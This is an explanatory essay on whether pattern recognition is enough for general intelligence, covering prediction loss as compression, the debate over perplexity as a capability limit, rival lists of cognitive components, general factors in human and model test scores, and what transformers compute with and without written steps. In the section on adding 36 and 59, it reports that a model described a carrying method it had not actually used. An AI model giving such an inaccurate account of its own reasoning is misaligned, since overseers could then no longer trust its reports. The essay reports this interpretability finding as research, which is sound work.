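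A card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason shows why it is plausible that people reason by recognising patterns. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but only about one person in ten gets it. Many choose E and 4, which match the vowel and even number in the rule. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox tried a rule with the same logical form, that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and about three-quarters of people correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. We would expect this improvement if people recognise familiar situations, but not if they apply logical rules regardless of content.

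This supports Margolis on how people usually think. It's harder to say what would count against him, since he can attribute any success on the abstract puzzle to a pattern the person had learned. His account also assumes that something holds the result of one recognition until the next one can use it, and that something notices when the chain has gone wrong. He thought that checking was more recognition, which is possible, but holding a result isn't recognition. Margolis is therefore best understood as defending the second reading of "enough", on which a recogniser runs repeatedly and has access to its earlier results. Alexander similarly suspects that logic grows out of layers of pattern-matching.

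### Prediction and code length

Language models are also recognisers that run repeatedly, but their developers train them first of all to predict. The usual measure of how well they do it is log loss, also called cross-entropy. If a model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is

loss = −log₂ p

in bits. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, 0.9 costs about 0.15, 0.1 costs about 3.3 and 0.01 costs about 6.6. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive, and a model that gave the right token no chance at all would have an infinite loss.

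The same number is the length of a code. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that −log₂ p is the smallest number of bits that can encode a token for someone who has the same model. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The losses add up to about 4.5 bits:

−log₂ 0.5 − log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.1 = −log₂ (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) = −log₂ 0.045 ≈ 4.5

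A method called arithmetic coding uses a language model's predictions to compress text. It assigns every possible text a slice of the line from 0 to 1 whose width equals the text's probability, then sends enough digits to identify a point in the right slice. More probable texts have wider slices, so they need fewer digits. The recipient runs the same model, works out the same slices and recovers the text. On a long text, the method uses only a couple of bits more than the model's total loss in bits. Training loss is this total divided by the number of tokens, so training a language model to predict is the same as training it to compress.

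This equivalence also means that any compressor can be used as a predictor, though it may be a poor one. In *Can gzip be a language model?*, Barry (2026) used gzip to generate imitation Shakespeare. Gzip is an ordinary file compressor that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones. Barry gave it some of the plays, then had a program search for the continuations that gzip could compress most. The output had speakers' names and lines of roughly the right shape, but it made very little sense.

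A network could compress a text well just by memorising it, unless the network's own size is counted too. The Large Text Compression Benchmark counts it when measuring how well programs compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a transformer that got them down to 105.39 million bytes, about 0.84 bits per byte, including the decoder and the network's initial weights. The final weights don't need to be sent, because the network learns as it compresses and the decoder repeats the same learning. This was the second-best result on the benchmark in September 2026. The network has 163 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Excellent compression of an encyclopedia evidently doesn't guarantee general intelligence, so those who argue from prediction must mean prediction closer to the limit of what is possible.

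### Predicting the murderer

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a well-known example of what predicting text well can involve. At the end of a detective novel, the detective gathers everyone in a room and announces the murderer's name. Predicting that name well seems to require working out who did it. The same goes for the last line of a proof or the output printed below a computer program. Much text records the result of some process, and the surest way to predict the result is to carry out the process or something equivalent to it.

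A model can often guess the murderer in a detective novel without following the clues. Like someone who has read a hundred such books, it might have learned that the murderer is seldom the obvious suspect. But shortcuts like this fail on some books, and a model that follows the clues would have a lower loss on those. The argument is that a predictor eventually can't improve any further through shortcuts alone.

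But solving the crime in a detective novel reduces a model's loss very little. If five suspects are equally likely, a model that guesses has a loss of 2.3 bits on the culprit's name, while a model that has solved the crime and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that difference is about 0.00002 bits per token. Even if the solution also helps the model predict the confession and everything after it, most of the loss comes from elsewhere, including choices that no amount of thought could predict, such as the butler's name.

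We can be more generous and suppose that 1 percent of all tokens need reasoning. A model that can't reason gives the right token 0.1 on average, and one that can gives it 0.9. The saving is

0.01 × (log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.1) = 0.01 × 3.17 ≈ 0.03 bits per token

A model could go from mostly failing at reasoning to mostly succeeding while its average loss hardly moved. Training still acts on the tokens that require reasoning, because gradient descent adjusts the model more for a token it gets wrong than for one it gets right. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, more of the remaining improvement comes from the difficult ones. But we can't tell from the average loss whether it has learned them. A perfect predictor and a very good one might also differ in exactly the abilities we care about. Even a perfect predictor would only predict, so theories of ideal agents have to add a way of choosing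 actions.

### The dispute over perplexity

The most prominent recent statement of the prediction argument is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, by OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026) writes that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki proposes that companies compare models by perplexity, which is another way of writing the average loss, and that they agree on limits they won't cross until they understand and can monitor their systems better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the average loss calculated with natural logarithms, so one unit equals about 1.44 bits.

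OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code, using base models. These have been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that last model, the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 to 47 percent. That's a modest change for such a difference in what the models can do, as we would expect from the calculation about reasoning tokens.

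Improvement has also sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's 13 published models for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast, though the estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend. The imaginary gain on reasoning tokens is also 0.022 in these units, so learning to reason would have looked like one ordinary year of progress at the older rate.

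People disagree about what caused the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. More importantly for the prediction argument, it points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

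Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made much the same objection in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit: it leaves out reinforcement learning, companies can shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, and the research group Epoch AI has scored the same models on an index that combines many benchmarks.

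| Model | Reasoning model? | Log-perplexity | Kaplan's capability score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores about 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index, a gap as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but scores well below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

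These figures count against the view that predicting text is all that matters, but much less against the view that pattern recognition is enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text with a single pass per token, and Pachocki notes that a chain of thought doesn't lower it. The capability tests let a model write as much as it needs to before answering. So the table roughly compares the first reading of "enough" with the second, and most of the difference comes from training a recogniser to make better use of repeated passes. METR's researchers suggest a similar explanation for why capability scores show no sudden acceleration in 2026 to match the fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises their hypothesis that models differ both in how well they predict and in how efficiently they use many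 output tokens, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much better prediction contributed to progress in 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The best such models gained 13.3 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Among models with the same perplexity, newer ones still scored higher, by 6.9 points a year, which is about 52 percent of that rate, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web pages, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI tested only code. Better prediction therefore seems to account for about half of the progress in these models, although the proportion could be quite different for the leading companies' models.

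In principle, a model can be very capable and still have arbitrarily bad perplexity, the standard measure of text prediction. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur. They also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, building such a system doesn't require better text prediction, and the rest depends on what the model learns to do with its own output.

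## Rival lists of the components of general intelligence

If general intelligence takes more than pattern recognition, it should be possible to say what else it takes, and several groups of researchers have tried. An engineer listed the parts a machine would need, and three cognitive modellers listed the parts that their field's programs already shared. Two other teams based their lists on the psychology of human abilities. The lists overlap less than one might hope, partly because some consist of mechanisms and others of abilities.

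### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he drew up his list. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems needed millions of trials and were still less reliable. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, suggests that the teenager has an advantage because of a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation would change. It lets a new driver foresee a skid without having to cause one. LeCun proposes a machine with six modules:

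- **Perception** turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- **The world model** fills in what perception missed and predicts where possible actions would lead.
- **The cost module** scores how bad a state is for the machine. Designers fix one part of it, which works like pain or hunger, and another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
- **The actor** proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors.
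- **Short-term memory** stores past, present and predicted states along with their costs.
- **The configurator** adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

The machine can act in two ways. In Mode-1, perception passes its estimate to the actor, which returns an action immediately. This is pattern recognition in a single pass. In Mode-2, the actor proposes a whole sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state *s* that follows each action *a*:

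sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

The cost module then adds up the costs of the predicted states:

total cost = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

Suppose a car is approaching a snowy bend. The actor proposes keeping the same speed, the world model predicts a skid, and the cost module returns a high number. The actor then looks for a sequence of actions with a lower cost. Because every module is differentiable, the machine can calculate how a small change in each action would change that cost, much as training calculates a slope for each weight. Once the actor has found a good sequence, it carries out only the first action or two, and the process starts again from the new sensor readings.

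Planning like this is slow, so LeCun also proposes training the actor to produce in one pass the actions that planning would have found. Similarly, an experienced driver brakes for snow out of habit, without simulating the outcome first.

LeCun says that others had already proposed almost all of these ideas and that he is offering a way to assemble them. He compares the fixed part of the cost module to the amygdala and the short-term memory to the hippocampus, but these comparisons don't show that a mind needs exactly these six parts. He also describes pattern completion as the basic idea behind training the world model. So his disagreement with people who think recognition is enough is about whether engineers have to lay out the modules in advance, rather than how machines should learn. On the third reading of "enough", engineers don't have to lay them out.

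Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) left open how to build the configurator, how exactly to train the critic and how to use the short-term memory. LeCun's group made more progress on the other parts. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video to predict abstract representations of missing parts of a scene. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects. The system predicted the results of many possible movements, chose those that ended closest to a picture of the goal, made the first movement and planned again. This is Mode-2 with a very simple cost and no configurator or critic. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models further.

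### The Common Model of Cognition

A cognitive architecture is a program that specifies the fixed structure of a mind, to which knowledge is then added. Researchers have built many since the 1970s. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom noticed that the leading ones had become similar, and in 2017 they published their shared features as a "standard model of the mind", later renamed the Common Model of Cognition. In Social Science Space's *Science & Social Science*, they compare the effort to the Standard Model of particle physics.

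The Common Model of Cognition has perception, motor control, a long-term memory for facts, a long-term memory for how to do things (procedural memory), and a working memory that connects them. On each cycle, procedural memory checks what is in working memory and selects one action. The action might request a fact or start a movement, and its result goes back into working memory for the next cycle. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) uses "reasoning" to mean a run of these steps, and the model has no separate module for it. This is close to Margolis's chain of recognitions, but adds the store for results that he took for granted.

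The list is deliberately incomplete. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *2017 Symposium*, a component may be missing because researchers haven't yet agreed on it, not because anyone thinks it unimportant. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord question whether the convergence of different architectures is good enough evidence. Their doubt is reasonable, because the architectures weren't developed independently. Laird and Rosenbloom developed one of them, Soar, with Allen Newell at Carnegie Mellon University, where Lebiere worked on another, ACT-R. Architectures can also become similar because their developers read the same papers.

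### Ten abilities and a score

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of correlations between human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100, split among narrower tests. A working memory test, for instance, might require a system to add a number to a list and then reverse the list. The researchers scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

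| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

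A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do in this assessment. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, such as what a user had said the day before. GPT-5 has had several successors, so its 2025 score of 57 is a poor guide to how the best models would score now.

The total depends heavily on the weights. Planning is worth one point, the same as judging music. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition leaves out acting autonomously and doesn't specify whether answering when prompted is enough.

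### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind published a rival list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting habits). Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

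They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting what percentage of the adults each system beats on each faculty. So far they have published profiles only of imaginary systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to create the tests.

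Burnell and colleagues say that their list covers what a system can do, not how it does it. Yet in their entry on reasoning, they add that automatic pattern matching would not normally count. These positions are hard to reconcile. If a system reliably draws valid conclusions from unfamiliar premises, it has to get credit for reasoning on a test of what it can do, whatever process it used.

They also recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, because developers may not disclose the parts or be able to separate them. But letting a model look up the date of a battle online tests its ability to search rather than its memory. On the fourth reading of "enough", that would matter only if someone else had built the search tool.

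### Where the lists agree

The table shows which proposals have an entry of their own on each list, and where the others put the same thing.

| Proposed component | LeCun | Common Model | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Lists with a separate entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Yes | Yes | Yes (vision, hearing) | Yes | **4** |
| Action or output | Yes (actor) | Yes (motor control) | Within other abilities | Yes (generation) | **3** |
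| Working or short-term memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within executive functions | **3** |
| Long-term memory | No | Yes (facts, skills) | Yes (storage, retrieval) | Yes | **3** |
| Executive control | Yes (configurator) | Within procedural memory | Within reasoning | Yes | **2** |
| Reasoning | Several modules together | Repeated cycles | Yes | Yes | **2** |
| World model | Yes | No | Within knowledge and vision | Within memory and problem solving | 1 |
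| Goals or drives | Yes (cost module) | Held in working memory | No | Within executive functions | 1 |
| Learning | How modules improve | Built into long-term memories | Within memory storage | Yes | 1 |
| Attention | Within configurator | Within control of perception | Within reasoning | Yes | 1 |
| Metacognition | No | Added without a module | No | Yes | 1 |
| General knowledge | Within world model | Within long-term memory | Yes | Within memory | 1 |
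| Reading and writing | No | No | Yes | Within perception and generation | 1 |
| Mathematics | No | No | Yes | Within reasoning and problem solving | 1 |
| Speed | No | No | Yes | Measured separately | 1 |
| Problem solving | No | No | Within reasoning | Yes | 1 |
| Social cognition | No | No | Spread over several abilities | Yes | 1 |

Only perception, the most obvious kind of pattern recognition, has a separate entry on all four lists. Memory nearly does too, but the term refers to different things. LeCun's short-term memory stores states and costs for the planner to use. In the Common Model, working memory is the hub that everything passes through. For Hendrycks and colleagues, memory is a score on tasks like reversing a list. A single machine could have all three, or it could get the score without either mechanism.

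Only LeCun's list has a separate entry for the world model, which he considers the main obstacle to progress. That isn't strong evidence against it, because a list of abilities has no obvious place for a world model. People don't do world-modelling as a task, but a world model might help them drive, cook and guess what will fall over.

### One mechanism, several abilities

Metacognition is an example of an ability that may not need its own mechanism. Some architectures, such as MIDCA and Clarion, have special modules that monitor ordinary thinking. Laird and colleagues argue that such modules are unnecessary. They would make more information available in working memory, including whether a retrieval succeeded, memories of past episodes, and imagined situations marked as imaginary. The agent can then use its ordinary reasoning cycle to think about itself as it does about anything else.

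One of their examples is an agent playing Wordle, a game of guessing five-letter words in which answers rarely repeat. The agent's memory returns "tripe", with signals that the word is rare but feels very familiar. The agent can't recall when it saw the word, but it infers that a rare word would be familiar only if it had been an earlier answer, so it discards "tripe". This is clearly metacognition, and the same part of the agent does this reasoning and plays the game.

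LeCun's driver is the opposite case, in which two mechanisms produce one ability. At first the driver brakes for snow by planning, and later by recognition. A passenger might not notice the change. Language models make the problem worse for lists of abilities. GPT-4 scored points for six of the ten abilities, although its developers hadn't built a separate part for history or arithmetic.

### The general factor in human test scores

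Psychologists faced the same question about people long before. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, lies behind all of them. To measure how much the scores have in common, researchers often look for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. They call it the first principal component. If *n* tests all correlate with one another to the same degree, *r*, its share of the total variation is

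share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, their first principal component accounts for 52 percent of the variance in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 percent as typical for people. The pattern holds across many sets of tests and populations, and *g* predicts how people do at school and work.

It's tempting to infer that one mechanism causes it, perhaps the speed or efficiency of the brain. But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that many mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Suppose that a mind has 1,000 small, independent mechanisms, each of which works better in some people than in others, and that every test uses a random 400 of them. Any two tests will share about 160. The correlation between their scores is the number they share divided by the number each uses:

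160 / 400 = 0.4

Five such tests again produce a general factor that accounts for 52 percent of the variation, yet only about ten of the 1,000 mechanisms contribute to all five. Thomson's model resembles the economist Robin Hanson's view of intelligence as a large collection of partly general tools. A later theory, mutualism, attributes the correlations to development. Abilities that began separately grow together because one helps a child learn another, as reading helps with mathematics. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary, which almost everyone accepts in some form, from *g* as a cause, which remains disputed.

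### The general factor in language models

Language models have a general factor too, and it is usually stronger than the human one. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that it accounted for 66 percent of the variation in 591 models' scores. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence, partly because the tests didn't cover spatial ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an earlier analysis of 29 models, found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

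Much of the general factor could reflect how large or how recent a model is. If we tested children aged four to fourteen together, their height, vocabulary and arithmetic would all correlate, because all three increase with age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined models' scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Krakauer removed the effect of release date from 19 models' scores on five tests, and the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Size and date therefore explain part of the pattern, but much of it remains, possibly because the models have similar designs and training text.

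The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that, on four tests, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The second group contained four models, so the drop could be due to chance. If it's real, reasoning models might contain a new mechanism, or some companies may simply have trained their models more heavily on mathematics than others did.

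Factor analysis can't distinguish these possibilities because it is based on differences between individuals. A mechanism that works equally well in every model creates no differences, so it can't appear as a factor, however essential it is. One mechanism can also produce several factors. If companies trained the same network design on amounts of code and legal text that varied independently, programming and law scores would form separate factors.

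To find out how many mechanisms there are, researchers have to damage or change one part of a system and record which abilities are affected. Henry Molaison's brain operation showed that forming lasting memories depends on a part of the brain that much of intelligence does not need. Correlations between healthy people's test scores had not established this. Researchers can run such experiments far more freely on a neural network, because they can switch any part of it off and back on.

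## Working in steps: what one pass can compute and what writing adds

Researchers can easily stop a language model from writing before it answers. The model runs a forward pass for every token, so without that writing it has only the passes in which it states the answer. Comparing its performance with and without the writing shows how much pattern recognition achieves in a direct answer and how much it achieves step by step.

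### Multiplying on paper

Rumelhart and colleagues asked in 1986 how people can do logic and mathematics if the brain's basic operations aren't logical. They answered that we can manipulate our surroundings to represent a problem. They thought making such representations sets people apart, since other animals also match patterns and anticipate events.

Their example was 343 × 822, of which they worked only the first step. The whole sum looks like this:

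```
      343
    × 822
   ------
      686
     6860
   274400
   ------
   281946
```

To multiply 343 by 822, we first see a 3 above a 2, recognise "three twos are six", and write 6. Then 4 × 2 gives 8 and 3 × 2 gives 6, which completes 686. The next digit of 822 is also a 2, so the second line is 686 again, moved one place to the left. For the 8, we also have to carry. 3 × 8 is 24, so we write 4 and carry 2. 4 × 8 is 32, and the carried 2 makes 34, so we write 4 and carry 3. 3 × 8 is 24 again, and the carried 3 makes 27, which completes 2744, moved two places to the left.

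Now we add the columns from the right. The units give 6. The tens give 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. The hundreds give 6 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 19, so we write 9 and carry 1. The thousands give 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. The ten-thousands give 7 + 1 = 8 and the hundred-thousands give 2, so the answer is 281,946.

When we multiply on paper, we recognize a familiar case at every step, whether it is a fact from the times tables, a small sum or the place to look next. We never have to remember more than a carried digit, because the paper holds everything else. Without the paper, we would have to keep 686 and 6860 in mind while working out 2744.

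This account must also explain how people do sums in their heads. Rumelhart and colleagues proposed that we learn to imagine the paper and then process what we imagine as if it were in front of us. To show that this needs no new kind of mechanism, they built two nearly identical networks for tic-tac-toe. One picks a move and the other predicts the opponent's reply. When each network's output becomes the other's input, the two networks simulate a game.

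The account explains how a recogniser can follow a method, but not where methods come from. Someone had to invent writing numbers in columns, though most of us learn such representations at school. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that inventing them may be the highest human intellectual ability, and may require abstract thinking that their account doesn't cover.

### What a big enough network can do

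In one sense, a big enough network can find an answer without working in steps. Universal approximation theorems from the late 1980s show that a network with a single middle layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as we like, if the layer has enough units. People sometimes cite these theorems as proof that networks can do anything.

But the theorems don't specify how many units are enough for a particular task, as *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out. A large enough lookup table can also match any function, but a table of products for pairs of 20-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10³⁹ entries, more than any computer could store. The theorems also don't guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that the network will give sensible outputs outside the range the theorems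 cover.

### Why a single pass is shallow

So we need to know how much bigger a network has to get as problems get longer. Computer scientists study this with circuits, which are diagrams of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the answer, so it counts the operations that must happen one after another.

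TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer can only solve problems in this class. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

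1. Within a layer, the model multiplies numbers, adds them up, compares them and takes weighted averages over the text.
2. Majority gates can count, so a circuit that has them can do each of these operations at a fixed depth, even when it has thousands of numbers to add.
3. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the depth of the whole pass is fixed too.

A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. This fixed depth also lets developers train transformers quickly on chips that do many calculations at once. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design will have a similar limit.

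The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough to point to any position in the text, but not to store the whole text in one number. The result concerns exact answers on inputs of every length, so a large model might still solve all the short cases. To show that a particular problem lies outside TC⁰, we usually also need an unproved conjecture. The most common one, which most experts believe, is that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

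This theory doesn't rule out multiplication. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that multiplication is in TC⁰. Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy while writing only the answer. They started with written steps in the training data and gradually removed them. People can't see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance, but that doesn't show that a model needs written steps to find it.

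### Tracking a series of swaps

A shell game with five cups is a better example of what a single pass can't do. Someone keeps swapping two of the cups, and we have to say where each one ends up. This is easy one swap at a time, since we only need to remember the current order. But a pass that handled one swap per layer would run out of layers.

One shortcut is to combine consecutive swaps before knowing which cups they affect. Swapping the first two places and then the second and third turns ABCDE into BCADE, which is the same as moving the first cup to third place. Combining in pairs reduces eight swaps to four rearrangements, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. A series of 1,024 swaps takes ten. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside models trained on this kind of task and found that they had learned to combine rearrangements in this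 way, and that none simulated the swaps one by one. Some of the models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders.

Even with the shortcut, the number of rounds grows with the length of the series, while the number of layers stays fixed. In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for series of every length.

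In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how many rearrangements of five objects small transformers could track before failing, using the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained the networks to predict the correct order after every rearrangement, so a lack of feedback can't explain the failures. Networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track for about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadrupled the number of rearrangements they could track.

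The limit comes from the transformer's design and doesn't apply to all recognisers. A recurrent network updates an internal state after each token, so a single reading is a long series of steps. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reports that a recurrent network and an extended version of the state-space model, a newer design, can each learn to track rearrangements with a single layer.

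### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of the model. This network's units, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers then tracked which features affected which others.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes two parallel paths that the model uses to add two numbers. One estimates the answer as somewhere near 92. The other works out the last digit using what the paper calls "lookup table" features, one of which responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in this process carries a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method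 with the carried 1.

This is recognition in a single pass, but it isn't a memorised list of sums, since the same last-digit feature also responded when the model had to supply the year of a journal volume in a citation. The picture is incomplete, because the readable network matched the original model's output only about half the time. The two paths also show why skill at short sums is weak evidence of skill at long ones. A rough size and a last digit are enough to determine a two-digit answer, but they would leave most of a 20-digit answer undetermined. A model that can write avoids this problem by writing out the carries.

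### What writing adds

In the shell game, a model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. Each pass then has only one swap to make, and its result enters the next pass at the bottom layer. Li and colleagues proved that *T* written steps are enough to carry out any circuit with *T* gates. For each gate, attention fetches the two inputs from the text, the layers compute the output, and the model writes it down for later gates to use.

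Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different amounts of writing can add, for an input of *n* tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that a computer can solve with a very small memory |
| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the cups |
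| Up to some power of *n* | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of *n* |

P includes sorting a list, finding a route through a network and solving a set of linear equations. To prove that transformers can reach these levels, Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealised form of attention and made small changes to the standard design, such as stopping each position from attending to itself. Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for working out arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving sets of linear equations, using remainders after division by a fixed prime in place of ordinary numbers. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve long versions of either problem in a single pass unless it becomes impractically large. With written working, five layers are enough for the expressions and four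 for the equations, whatever the length.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The number of steps can also be impractically large. A method that takes *n*² steps on a text of *n* tokens would need ten billion forward passes for 100,000 tokens.

Small networks can learn to use written steps. Li and colleagues trained transformers to track the order of five objects as they were rearranged. Without writing, the transformers usually got about 20 percent right, which is chance. Some networks were trained to predict the running order but couldn't read it back, and they also failed on long series. Those that wrote the running order down and read it solved the task. In a study by He and colleagues, networks trained to write every step were right every time, on series of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler,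 accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, which is chance. Networks that wrote down the order only after every second or fourth rearrangement also did no better than chance.

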